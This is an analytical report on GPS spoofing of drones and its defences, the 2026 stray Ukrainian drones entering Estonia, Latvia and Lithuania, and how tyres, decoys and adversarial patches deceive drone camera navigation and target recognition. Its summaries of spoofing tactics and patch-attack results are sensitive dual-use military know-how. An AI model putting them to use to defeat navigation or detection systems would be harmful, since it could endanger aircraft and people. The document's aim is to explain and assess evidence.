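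Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while counterfeits from a single transmitter all come from one direction, often from near the horizon. An antenna array, a group of antennas working together, can compare how each signal reaches its elements and reduce its sensitivity towards a suspicious source. Zeng and colleagues cite the Gray Eagle, a large US military drone, as carrying an array to resist jamming. A simpler measure is metal shielding around the antenna, which blocks signals from low angles.

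The main limit is weight. An array needs space between its elements, extra electronics and power, all of which shorten a small drone's flight. Shielding is lighter, but a multi-rotor tilts whenever it accelerates, which exposes the antenna to the ground on one side and hides satellites on the other. An array may be practical for a delivery drone that already carries a heavy parcel, but probably not for a small police drone.

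A receiver can also look for distortions in the signal, which requires no new antenna. But reflections from buildings and hills distort genuine signals in similar ways, and a moving drone constantly encounters new reflections.

The Texas team wanted civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kg) to have navigation that could withstand or at least detect a set of standard attacks. It is reasonable to focus on the aircraft that can do the most damage, but this threshold would have exempted the Hornet Mini the team had just captured.

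### Comparing the fix with the drone's own motion

Most small drones will therefore depend on sensors they already carry. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), which covers electric passenger aircraft, recommends checking satellite positions against inertial sensors, lidar and cameras. Aryal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also regard redundant sensors as the practical defence for small drones, but many of these drones rely on GPS alone or have weak inertial sensors.

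Weak sensors limit the check because their position errors grow over time. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the position computed from it is off by ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.05 m/s² puts the position off by 2.5 m after ten seconds and 90 m after a minute. The drone can easily recognise a sudden jump of 50 m as false, but a 50 m discrepancy that built up over a minute is much harder to distinguish from sensor error.

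Zeng and colleagues call attacks that stay within this tolerance "covert" and describe several. One turned a drone's heading by 1.13° over 670 seconds without triggering an alarm, a change that would put the drone nearly 200 m off course after 10 km. Another, tested on a vehicle, produced an error of 157 m in 100 seconds. Such attacks need a good model of the target's navigation system, so they suit a well-equipped military opponent better than someone trying to bring down a neighbour's drone. Signals that cover a whole region, such as Russia's spoofing from Kaliningrad, can't be closely tailored to every aircraft they reach.

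Machine learning might pick up patterns that a fixed threshold misses. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study at East Texas A&M University that used a public collection of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. The team held back 22 whole flights for testing, so that the models couldn't succeed by recognising a flight from their training data. The eight models used only records of how the drone moved, with no GPS data. Presumably they detect spoofing from the drone's reaction to the false position. If so, a slow drift that calls for only gentle corrections would be the hardest to detect.

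The best results came from models already trained on other data recorded over time. Given ten consecutive readings, one of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences caught with the share of alerts that were correct. Harrison doesn't give the two error rates separately. The score could mean, for example, that the model missed 2.5% of the abnormal sequences and 2.5% of its alerts were false, or that it caught every abnormal sequence but 4.9% of its alerts were false.

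If half the test sequences were abnormal, the first of those combinations means that about 2.5% of normal sequences set off an alert. A drone that checked one sequence a second would then raise a false alarm about every 40 seconds. Requiring several alerts in a row would help, but less than it would if neighbouring sequences from the same flight did not resemble each other. This resemblance also makes 22 flights a small test, however many sequences they contain. The team has so far run the models only on recordings and plans to run the checks during flight next.

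### Deceiving the camera as well

Visual odometry estimates movement without relying on the accelerometers. In 2022, Nemcovsky, Yaakoby and colleagues showed in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* that an adversarial patch can corrupt this estimate too. They computed patterns to mislead a neural network that performs visual odometry. In a simulated city, they placed the pattern on the side of a building, like a large advertisement.

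The table gives the highest average errors reported. Each error is the distance between the estimated and true end positions as a share of the distance travelled.

| Test | Distance travelled | Error | In metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, pattern computed for that route | 10 m | 103% | 10.3 m |
| Simulation, one pattern for many known routes | 10 m | 80% | 8.0 m |
| Simulation, routes not used to compute the pattern | 10 m | 61% | 6.1 m |
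| Simulation, closed loop | 45 m | 71% | 32 m |
| Real drone images, pattern computed for that route | 1.56 m | 34% | 0.53 m |
| Real drone images, new routes | 1.56 m | 19% | 0.30 m |

Random patterns and scrambled versions of the computed pattern did not increase the error, so the effect depends on the pattern's design and not just on having something bright in view. The closed-loop error is large partly because the network was already well off course without any attack, and the pattern added less error than it did on fixed routes. The real images came from a small DJI drone in an indoor arena, over a distance of barely a metre and a half. They are evidence that the weakness isn't an artefact of computer graphics, but no drone in the study flew off course because of a pattern.

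The pattern's size is a serious obstacle outdoors. The pattern filled 22.2% of the camera's view in the simulation and 8.8% in the arena. A downward-facing camera 50 m up might see an area of 58 m by 43 m, and 8.8% of that is about 220 m², not much smaller than a tennis court. The drone would also fly past the pattern within seconds. A forward-facing camera on a drone flying slowly between buildings is more exposed. Satellite reception is also worst near tall buildings, so the drone relies most on its camera there.

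To defeat the cross-check, an attacker would have to make the two false movements agree. If the satellite fix drifts east while the pattern makes the camera's estimate drift north, the disagreement is a warning. Khazraei and colleagues kept several false inputs consistent in their simulated landing attack, but they assumed the attacker had access to the data inside the drone. From outside, the attacker would need to know the route, the camera's view and the visual-odometry network, and keep the false satellite signals matched to all of them as the drone moved. A camera check therefore makes spoofing considerably harder, even though an attacker can also deceive the camera, provided the drone's software doesn't simply average the two estimates when they disagree.

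## Ukrainian strike drones off course in NATO airspace

In 2026 dozens of Ukrainian drones bound for targets in Russia strayed into the NATO members Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. Ukraine blames Russian transmitters. These affect ships, airliners and phone networks across a whole region, whereas the Texas team at White Sands aimed counterfeit signals at one helicopter from a nearby hill. There is strong evidence that Russia sends false satellite signals, but much less that these signals diverted any particular drone. Even specialists who blame Russia for the interference disagree about whether it meant the drones to enter NATO territory.

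### From a power station chimney to an alert in three countries

Ukraine's long-range drones fly north towards Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, passing close to the Baltic states' borders, according to Defense News. In 2025, ships and aircraft in the region experienced interference almost daily. The crashes in Estonia began on 25 March 2026, when a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station. Two more came down on 31 March, according to defence minister Martin Herem's list in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026).

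On 7 May a drone struck an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. The tanks were empty, and the recent incursions had injured nobody, according to KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia had deliberately used electronic warfare to divert Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia. Latvia's defence minister resigned, which left the coalition without a majority, and the prime minister quit within days.

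On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over southern Estonia, the first time an allied jet had downed one believed to be Ukrainian. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said it had probably been heading for Russia. He had told Ukraine to keep its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible". Ukraine's foreign ministry apologised and said Moscow was deliberately sending the drones off course.

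The next day an unidentified drone crossed into Lithuania. Authorities in Vilnius closed the airport, cleared parliament and told residents to take shelter. Antena 3's *Drona ucraineană doborâtă de un pilot român arată o nouă problemă* reports that the president and prime minister went to bunkers and that the drone came from Belarus. NATO jets escorted it until the military lost contact. Defense News attributes the alert to Russian interference, but the Lithuanian defence ministry initially described the drone only as unidentified.

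French jets shot down a drone over Latvia in June, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days*. In Estonia, people found a drone on 3 June and the remains of another on 24 August.

The longest recorded flight took place on the night of 10–11 November. A drone entered Lithuania from Belarus, possibly crossed a corner of Poland, and flew north through Kaunas County, according to Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026). It then crossed Latvia into Estonia. Lithuania's crisis centre at first cited poor weather or the risk of opening fire as the reason NATO jets had not shot it down. Later that day, Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reported two failed attempts.

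On 27 November another drone briefly entered Latvia. The armed forces sent up an interceptor drone alongside NATO's jets but did not specify the intruding drone's type or origin, according to Vesti.bg's *Латвия и Естония издадоха предупреждения за въздушна заплаха заради дронове* (2026).

At the start of December, Herem said 39 Ukrainian drones had been in Estonian airspace that year, on 12 days. Six had crashed on Estonian territory, including the one the Romanian pilot destroyed. The true total may be higher, because Estonian radar detects objects below 100 m only intermittently.

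Russia launched the drone that hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, at the end of May and wounded two people. It also launched the roughly 20 drones that entered Poland in September 2025, so neither case is evidence about diverted Ukrainian drones.

### How a false position turns a drone west

The popular account of the diversion comes from an article in The Telegraph, which Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, summarised in a piece titled *The Telegraph*. In that account, Russia jams the drone's receiver, then sends a fake signal indicating that the drone is much deeper in Russia than it is, so the drone turns west.

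Suppose a drone is flying north on a route 40 km east of the Estonian border, and false signals place it 60 km east of its true position. Counting kilometres eastwards from the border,

reported position = true position + 60.

The drone is at 40, but its software puts it at 100 and steers west until the reported position is 40 again. At that moment

true position = 40 − 60 = −20,

so the drone is 20 km inside Estonia. It then resumes its northward course, parallel to the planned route. At 180 km/h the correction takes 20 minutes if the drone flies due west. If the genuine signals return, the software finds the drone 60 km too far west and steers it back, and it leaves Estonia about seven minutes later. Most of the drones that Herem counted stayed for only minutes, which fits this pattern but also fits a drone that simply clips the border.

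After jamming, the drone's software may accept even a 60 km jump in position as a correction of its own drift.

The constant offset is also a simplification, because a transmitter that covers a region tends to give every receiver that accepts its signals nearly the same false position, wherever the receiver really is. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in the positions that ships broadcast. It counted an event only if at least two ships from the same area, typically 10 km in radius, jumped to within about 10 m of each other. It found such events frequently around Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland, and around St Petersburg.

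If a false signal reports a fixed position, the drone's software registers no progress as it flies. If that position is 60 km east of the next point on the route, the drone flies west until the signal fades, another sensor overrides it or the fuel runs out. The false position therefore determines the direction of the error, but the 60 km doesn't determine its size.

### When the false signal carries the wrong date

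A satellite fix includes the time as well as the position. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told The Telegraph that Russia also sends dates that are wrong by years or decades. Computers that accept them may crash, restart or shut down.

The receiver needs the right time to calculate where each satellite is. Satellites move at nearly 4 km per second, so a clock error of one second puts their calculated positions off by nearly 4 km. If the clock is wrong by years, the receiver may search for satellites below the horizon and fail to find the ones overhead, even after the false signal has stopped.

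A clock jump can also disrupt other software that calculates how much time has passed. If the clock jumps by ten years, a program that estimates movement by multiplying speed by the time since the last reading would calculate that a drone flying at 50 m/s had moved about 16 million km. Well-designed software avoids this by measuring intervals with a separate clock that only counts forwards.

Faragher said the false dates were meant to make drones fall out of the sky. A drone whose navigation computer has shut down is unlikely to fly a steady course into Estonia, so the false dates fit an effort to defend Russian ports better than a plan to send drones abroad.

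### Tracing the transmitters

Researchers from Gdynia Maritime University in Poland and the University of Colorado have located two sources of GPS interference on the Kaliningrad coast to within about a kilometre. Their results appear in UNDEF's *Los investigadores se centran en los orígenes de las interferencias GPS*, an Argentine reprint of a 2025 Defense News article. They traced a jamming attack in March 2025 to the naval town of Baltiysk, and a jamming attack in April and a spoofing attack in May to the area around an antenna site at Okunevo. Both places are close to known electronic warfare units.

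Gattis and colleagues describe how to locate a jammer or spoofer using several recorders around the Gulf of Gdańsk. The same signal reaches the recorders at slightly different times. If it reaches one a millionth of a second before another, the transmitter is 300 m nearer to the first. The time difference between each pair of recorders puts the transmitter somewhere on a curve, and the curves from several pairs cross at its position. Between April and June 2025, the team located one spoofer, whose false positions moved in a circle, and a separate jammer.

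Measurements from a research vessel later that year suggest that the transmitters are coordinated. *Shipborne Observations near the Kaliningrad Border* (2025), a joint report by Gdynia Maritime University and GPSPATRON, which makes detection equipment, identified one spoofing signal and three kinds of jamming that started and stopped together. GPSPATRON has a commercial interest in the problem, but the findings agree with the other work.

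The figures most news reports repeat are harder to check. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36 by May 2026, and that their signals reached up to 450 km. The Straits Times' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* noted that he didn't explain how the regulator had measured the range. Alexander Litreev, a cybersecurity expert, called the estimates "quite realistic" in The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep*, but he based this on the general weakness of satellite signals and gave no antenna count of his own.

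According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja zwiększyła możliwości spoofingu GPS. Zakłócenia mogą uderzyć w Polskę*, the regulator estimated the range from disturbances in the position broadcasts of aircraft. The range is shorter for low-flying drones, because the interfering signals travel roughly in straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the height in metres. For an airliner at 11,000 m that is about 430 km, and an antenna on a 30 m mast adds about 22 km, which brings the total very close to the Lithuanian figure. For a drone at 100 m, the total is only about 63 km.

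The Kaliningrad transmitters probably didn't cause most of the Estonian incidents, although much of the press coverage blames them. Narva, at the northern end of Estonia's border with Russia, is some 700 km from the Kaliningrad coast, which puts low-flying drones there beyond the transmitters' horizon. Unusual weather can carry signals farther, and drones don't always fly low, but transmitters near St Petersburg are a more plausible cause. Winkel and colleagues found that the reported positions of ships there were displaced by about 50 km, and an anonymous open-source researcher quoted by UNDEF used aircraft data to trace the jamming that affects Estonia to the same area.

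Satellites are another possible source of interference. *Chasing Lightning* (2026) reports bursts of interference from space that affected receivers in the Baltic region most, but it found strong events on only 75 days in data spanning at least 2020 to 2025. These bursts are too rare to explain interference that occurs almost every day.

Winkel and colleagues caution that ship data alone can't prove who is responsible, and their method also flagged doubtful events around Amsterdam. Together with the radio measurements, though, the data are strong evidence that Russia spoofs satellite signals in the region. Moscow has frequently denied such accusations, calling them a Western smear.

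### What diverted the drones

Sybiha said Ukraine's own investigations had "proved" that Russian electronic warfare diverted the drones. Ukraine knows the planned routes, so it is better placed than anyone to judge. But it also owes its allies an explanation for explosions on their soil, and Russian interference would be less embarrassing than a programming mistake.

Herem was more cautious and named two possible causes: human or technical error in a drone's settings, and the effects of Russian air defence, "electronic or kinetic". The surviving parts of the drones that crashed in Estonia had not established the cause. A near miss or damage to a wing could send a drone off course without any false signal.

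Kuliesius said the interference peaks during Ukrainian drone attacks. This timing is consistent with spoofing diverting the drones, but doesn't establish it. Russia has good reason to switch its transmitters on when drones approach, so the interference would peak then even if all the stray drones had gone off course for other reasons.

A drone's flight path also does not establish why it went off course. The November drone covered more than 400 km between the Belarusian border and southern Estonia. Either a false position or a wrongly entered waypoint could make a drone fly parallel to its planned route like that. It passed roughly 40 km from the Kaliningrad exclave, close enough for a transmitter there to reach it, but by then it was already off course inside Lithuania. Herem said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for the deviation.

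Spoofing or jamming probably diverted some of the drones, since they fly through an area of heavy interference and many depend on satellite navigation. Investigators would need a drone's flight log to prove that this happened to it. A sudden jump in satellite position while the inertial sensors recorded steady flight would suggest spoofing, but if all the sensors recorded the same wrong route, that would suggest a programming error.

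### Whether Russia meant them to enter NATO territory

Official statements and news reports often treat interference, diversion and intent as a single accusation. The main parties differ on each.

| | Russia sends false signals | The signals diverted drones | Russia meant the drones to enter NATO territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes, citing its own investigations | Says Moscow acts on purpose |
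| Lithuania | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estonia | Blames Russia for the interference | Possible but unproven | Herem reached no such finding |
| Russia | Denies it | Denies it | Denies it and accuses the Baltic states |
| Outside specialists | Yes | Many consider it likely | Divided |

Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said Russia was deliberately redirecting the drones into Baltic airspace. Sybiha made the narrower claim that drones were deliberately diverted "from their targets in Russia". Any country under attack would try to divert incoming drones, whether or not they then crossed a border.

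Specialists who have studied the signals tend to think the interference is defensive. Jaroslaw Cydejko of Gdynia Maritime University told Defense News in 2025 that the effects on neighbouring countries were largely collateral. Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center said the aim was to avoid being hit by drones. Both spoke before the 2026 crashes, so they were explaining the interference, not the stray drones.

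Spencer Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security told The Telegraph that Russia was knowingly creating political crises in NATO countries. OKO.press argues that the transmitters' location in Kaliningrad shows they are not only for the war in Ukraine. But Kaliningrad also has many military sites that Russia would want to protect from drones, so the location fits either purpose.

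The direction of the false positions is a better clue. A false position turns a drone west only if it lies east of the drone's destination. In the ship data, false positions cluster around Kaliningrad. A drone bound for the Gulf of Finland that accepted one of these would head north-east, and if it was already over Russia it would fly deeper into Russia. But the false positions near St Petersburg lie east of Ust-Luga, one of the ports that Ukraine attacks. A drone bound for Ust-Luga that accepted one of those would fly roughly west or south-west, towards Estonia.

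Signals meant to protect St Petersburg could therefore push drones into Estonia without anyone planning it. This inference rests on the map and on ship data collected in the winter before the crashes, and the transmitters may have sent drones different signals in May.

The small share of drones that entered Estonia is also evidence against a systematic effort. Herem said that thousands of drones had attacked targets near Estonia and only 39 had entered the country. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is under 2%. Because the routes run along the border, even random errors would send some drones across it. Drones that strayed the other way would come down in Russia, where no NATO government would count them.

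None of this clears Russia, which must have known by the end of March 2026 that drones were coming down in Estonia. By late May the interference was, in Kuliesius's words, "systemic, permanent". An analyst featured in RUSI's *What to know about Russia’s GPS jamming operation in Europe* (2025) had already suggested that Russia began jamming and spoofing to protect its infrastructure, then realised that the "disruption and disquiet" abroad was useful. The public evidence best supports the charge that Russia knowingly accepts the danger to its neighbours. Showing that it aims drones at them would require further evidence, such as an intercepted order or false positions that changed to guide a drone across the border.

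### Russia's charge against the Baltic states

The Kremlin used the incidents to accuse the Baltic states of letting Ukraine launch drones from their territory, according to OKO.press. Vesti.ru's *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии* (2026) reported a different version, in which Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe said that Estonia provides its airspace for attacks on north-western Russia. All three Baltic governments reject the accusation as disinformation, according to TASR's *Vzdušný priestor Estónska narušilo tento rok 39 ukrajinských dronov*.

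The launch claim does not fit the known flights well. The November drone entered Lithuania from Belarus, Russia's ally, so it is unlikely to have been launched from Lithuanian soil. The airspace claim is harder to disprove, because low-flying drones can escape radar. But a government that had agreed to the flights would have little reason to ask Ukraine to keep its drones away or to let a Romanian pilot shoot one down. Herem also pointed out that if there had been a deliberate corridor through Estonia, more than 39 of several thousand drones would probably have used it.

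Spoofing makes such accusations easier to sustain because a false signal leaves no physical trace at the crash site, unlike a missile, whose fragments help to identify its maker. The only wreckage is a Ukrainian drone, so Ukraine has to apologise and Russia can cite the wreckage as evidence against its neighbours.

### Alerts, airports and daily life

Nobody had died in the Baltic incidents by late May, but strike drones carry explosives, and the one that hit the Latvian depot could have done far more damage if the tanks had been full. The alerts affect many more people than the crashes. Latvia issued nine in May, some for drones it never confirmed. Tricarico (2026), in *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten*, reported in June that warning apps in the region were going off almost every day. People may start to ignore such frequent alerts.

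Vilnius closed its airport because of a drone, but the interference can also disrupt flights directly. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, in April and May 2024 because the airport's landing systems relied entirely on GPS. Most large airports and modern airliners have alternatives to GPS. The interference also degrades mobile networks in Lithuania near the exclave, and online bus timetables in Klaipėda stop working when it peaks.

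### Shooting down a friend's drone

NATO jets patrol the Baltic states, but each national government decides whether to fire. The choice is difficult even when everyone agrees that the drone is Ukrainian, because shooting it down may drop debris or a live warhead on a village, and letting it fly on may allow it to hit something else.

Governments could also use ground-based defences, but Herem said that keeping Estonia's existing systems permanently ready would take more than 1,000 people. Estonian and Russian gunners near the border avoid firing towards each other's territory, so drones that fly along it are hard for either side to hit. Herem estimated that even Russia and Ukraine, with years of practice, stop at most about 80% of petrol-engined drones.

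On 20 May and 27 November, the authorities did not at first identify the drones. A government used to stray Ukrainian drones may assume that the next unidentified drone is another one, and react too slowly if Russia has sent it.

Uncertainty about Russia's intent makes a collective response difficult. After a drone launched by Russia hit Galați, Romania's foreign minister said the strike could justify consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which provides for talks when a member feels threatened. When a Ukrainian drone hits a Latvian depot, however, allies first have to agree on whether Russia caused the strike, and then on whether it did so deliberately. Keir Giles of Chatham House told The Telegraph that Russia has no reason to stop the interference because it faces no consequences for it.

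Governments can act against the interference without settling the question of intent. Eight European countries complained to the United Nations about the interference in March 2025, a year before the first of the Estonian crashes. The radio measurements and the disruption to aviation support that complaint even without evidence about drones.

Ukraine can reduce the risk most directly. It is fitting newer drones with antennas that filter out false signals, and with cameras and inertial sensors that hold a course when the satellite link fails. Until this equipment is common, Ukraine could plan routes further from the border, as Pevkur asked. In the example above, a drone 80 km from Estonia would still be 20 km inside Russia after the same 60 km error. However, the flights would be longer and might pass more air defences. Ukraine could also add a crash-resistant flight recorder, which would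 help show whether a false signal had diverted the drone, but Russia would learn how the drone navigates if it recovered the recorder.

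## Disguises and decoys against drones that recognise targets by camera

A drone that steers by camera can ignore false satellite signals, which is one reason Ukraine is fitting cameras to its newer long-range drones. Jamming has also led makers of small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which usually carry explosives into their targets, to adopt camera steering. A pilot flies an FPV drone by live video, but the radio link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees and buildings and comes closest to the jammers that protect the target. The camera still works, so makers have the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. An enemy who can't stop such a drone by radio may still be able to change what its camera sees.

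### Steering by the ground and by the target

Terrain matching gives a drone its position without satellites. The drone carries stored pictures of the ground along its route, and its software looks for the place where the live picture fits best. A simple version tries many offsets (u, v) and picks the one with the highest score

C(u, v) = Σ I(x, y) × M(x + u, y + v),

where I is the brightness of the live picture at each point and M that of the stored one, both measured from their average. A good match corrects the error that visual odometry builds up during the flight. The method struggles over water, snow or unbroken fields, where many offsets score about the same.

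Height can also limit camera navigation. Skydio, a US drone maker, told the Washington think tank CSIS for its 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that its visual odometry at first worked only below 30 m, because too little ground detail was visible from higher up. The company says it has since raised the limit to 300 m.

Terminal guidance takes over for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. It takes two forms. In a pixel lock, a person marks something in the video and a tracker follows it without needing to identify it. In automatic target recognition, a neural network searches the picture, sorts what it finds into classes such as "tank" or "truck", and tracks it. Disguising a tank so that it doesn't resemble any particular object may defeat automatic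 target recognition, but it does little against a pixel lock once a person has recognised the tank.

### How well it works in Ukraine

The most widely repeated figure comes from CSIS, which reports that automatic guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS also describes this as a three- to fourfold gain, but that is correct only for a starting rate of about 20%. From 10%, the gain would be seven- or eightfold. CSIS is independent of the manufacturers, but it drew on interviews with them and with Ukrainian officials, not on a count of flights. Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Defense One (2026) reports a similar fourfold gain for one guidance module, but that claim comes from the module's manufacturer, The Fourth Law, so it adds little independent support.

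The use of AI guidance has grown quickly from a small base. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) cited an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, but this was a goal, not a delivery figure. According to Trench Art, FPV drones were the first to get the technology on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

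RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, describes those longer-range drones as semi-autonomous, with a range of 30–200 km. It cites analysts' assessment that there were 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. This is better evidence of use than a maker's claim, but it doesn't give a success rate, because outsiders don't know how many drones Ukraine launched or how many of the 130 hits depended on the software. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) covers Russia's work on the same technology.

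### Tyres on Russian bombers

In the autumn of 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base, which Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked repeatedly. Some observers took the tyres for crude armour, but The War Zone thought it more likely that they were meant to confuse weapons that compare a camera picture with stored images of their targets (*Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). By October 2024, DroneXL (2024) was reporting up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

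The War Zone's headline says the US military has confirmed the site's explanation for the tyres, based on remarks by Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public discussion of AI in September 2024. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) reports her view more cautiously, saying the tactic "likely" aims to do this.

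Moore was well placed to know how recognition models behave, and her remark is good evidence that tyres can disrupt some of them. In her reported remarks, she did not cite a Russian order, name a weapon that had missed or give a failure rate. Her command covers the Middle East, not Ukraine, and she mentioned the tyres to make a point about retraining software. Russia's purpose is therefore a reasonable inference, and the effect on real weapons is unproven. The War Zone called the effect unknown when the first pictures appeared.

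The effect would also depend on the weapon. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine was using cruise missiles with infrared cameras, including Storm Shadow and, reportedly, a land-attack version of its own Neptune. Tyres might break up the heat outline that such a missile looks for. According to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, they might confuse both scene matching and automatic target recognition. But no covering can mislead a drone that simply flies to the coordinates of a parking space, because it does not use images of the aircraft.

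Moore worried mainly about how long it takes to respond. If users need six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on them, she argued, the enemy can put something else on the aircraft the next day and make the model fail again. She wanted the people who notice a change to label new pictures and retrain the model themselves. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies work in roughly this way, training small models on small sets of images that they can update quickly.

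### What the June 2025 strikes can settle

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases, including Olenya, with small drones hidden in lorries and driven close to the bases. Its footage shows drones reaching bombers that had tyres on their wings. According to Ukraine, operators steered the drones by video, and software took over on some of them when the signal failed.

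The strikes show that tyres don't protect a bomber from a drone pilot who can see it, because a four-engined aircraft on an open apron is recognisable with or without them. The tyres evidently didn't work as armour either. The strikes are weak evidence about whether tyres confuse image-matching software. Where a person chose the aircraft, the software didn't have to recognise it as a plane, and where software finished the flight, it may only have followed a planned route to a known parking space.

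Judging the tyres would require data on how often weapons that recognise targets automatically hit covered and uncovered aircraft under similar conditions, which neither side has published. Although the tyres failed in June 2025, Russia could reasonably keep using them, because a cruise missile with an infrared camera might still fail to recognise a covered bomber that an FPV pilot hits easily.

### Patches that hide cars from the air

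Researchers have measured the effect of adversarial patches, unlike that of the tyres, but on parked cars rather than bombers. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (May 2026), Woo and Lee studied patterns that lower a detector's confidence that a car is present. Their white-box attack targeted YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. They compared patterns on the roof, around the car and along its two sides, first by pasting them into photographs of a street.

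When the patterns were added digitally, the one around the car worked best, lowering the detector's confidence by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof pattern and 67% for the side pattern. When they were printed, the roof pattern worked better than the one around the car. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the effect of a pattern on the road depends on its exact position relative to the car, while a roof pattern moves with the car and stays in view. They did not report testing a printed side pattern.

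The printed results in the 2026 paper come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, a study from Adelaide by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021). The 2026 paper credits them in its table, and the scores and numbers of video frames are identical, so it doesn't independently repeat the printed test. Its pasted patterns also differ from the ones the Adelaide team printed. The 2021 study's own pasted and printed results therefore give a fairer measure of how much effectiveness patterns lose when printed.

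| Scene and position | Fall in confidence, pasted | Fall in confidence, printed |
|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

Printing the roof pattern barely reduced its effect in the street test, which Du and colleagues filmed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up. In the car park, which they filmed from a drone at 60 m, the printed pattern lost much of its effect on two of the three cars. The abstract of the 2026 paper gives only the street results for the roof pattern, which makes it look more dependable than it was in the only drone test. If a detector starts with a confidence of 0.9 and needs 0.5 to report a car, a 25% fall leaves the car visible at 0.68, whereas a 79% fall hides it.

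Woo and Lee also computed some patterns with simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light. They conclude that this doesn't help, as Du and colleagues had found. Even on test pictures with simulated bad weather, the roof pattern computed with weather lowered the detector's confidence by 54%, and the one computed without it by 64%. But the patterns computed with weather lowered average precision more in all six comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Average precision combines how many cars a detector finds with how often its detections are right. The average fall in confidence doesn't measure how many cars the detector misses, so the finding is less firm than the paper's conclusion suggests. Simulated weather alone, with no pattern, cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 34%.

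An earlier benchmark, *EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024), had already shown that the effect of patterns pasted onto vehicle roofs depends heavily on the drone's height. It contains 6,284 drone pictures taken from 50, 70 and 90 m, with nearly 91,000 labelled vehicles. Against YOLOv8, a newer detector, a white-box pattern cut average precision from about 98% to 34% at 50 m and from 99% to 10% at 70 m. At 90 m, where the pattern covers far fewer pixels, average precision was still 75%. With the stronger of two black-box patterns, it was 94%, 83% and 97% at the three heights.

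The patterns transferred unevenly between detectors. The pattern computed against YOLOv8 cut the score of another detector, DETR, to 31% at 50 m, lower than the pattern computed against DETR itself did. The pattern computed against DETR left YOLOv8's score at 92%.

Both studies also tested coverings that were not designed to fool a model, which are the closest they come to testing tyres. Random patterns on the roof cut the score of Woo and Lee's weaker detector from 56% to 20%. Sun and colleagues' stronger detectors stayed above 90% under random noise or a simple cover. Moore's remark about "a lot of" models may therefore be accurate but not apply to a well-trained one.

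All of these tests used fixed recordings. During a weapon's final approach, the target grows larger in the camera image, so a pattern that works at 70 m may fail at 20 m. Most of the FlyTrap umbrella patterns similarly stopped working as the drone came closer. None of the tests involved a tracker that had already locked on to the car with a person's help.

### Missed targets, decoys and the wrong vehicle

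If the software misses a target, the attacker loses an opportunity and perhaps a drone. A person watching the whole video can spot the overlooked vehicle, but someone shown only the software's candidates cannot, because the vehicle isn't among them.

A decoy is meant to make an attacker waste a weapon on something worthless. CSIS gives two different accounts of how well recognition software handles decoys and camouflage. In its summary, it says that AI counters those that deceive the human eye, but later it calls them one of the most pressing challenges for automatic recognition and says that they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both accounts could be true of different decoys. Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, which a person might well recognise as flat from a low angle and a model trained on overhead pictures might not. A good inflatable tank could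 fool both, so having a person confirm the target offers limited protection against decoys.

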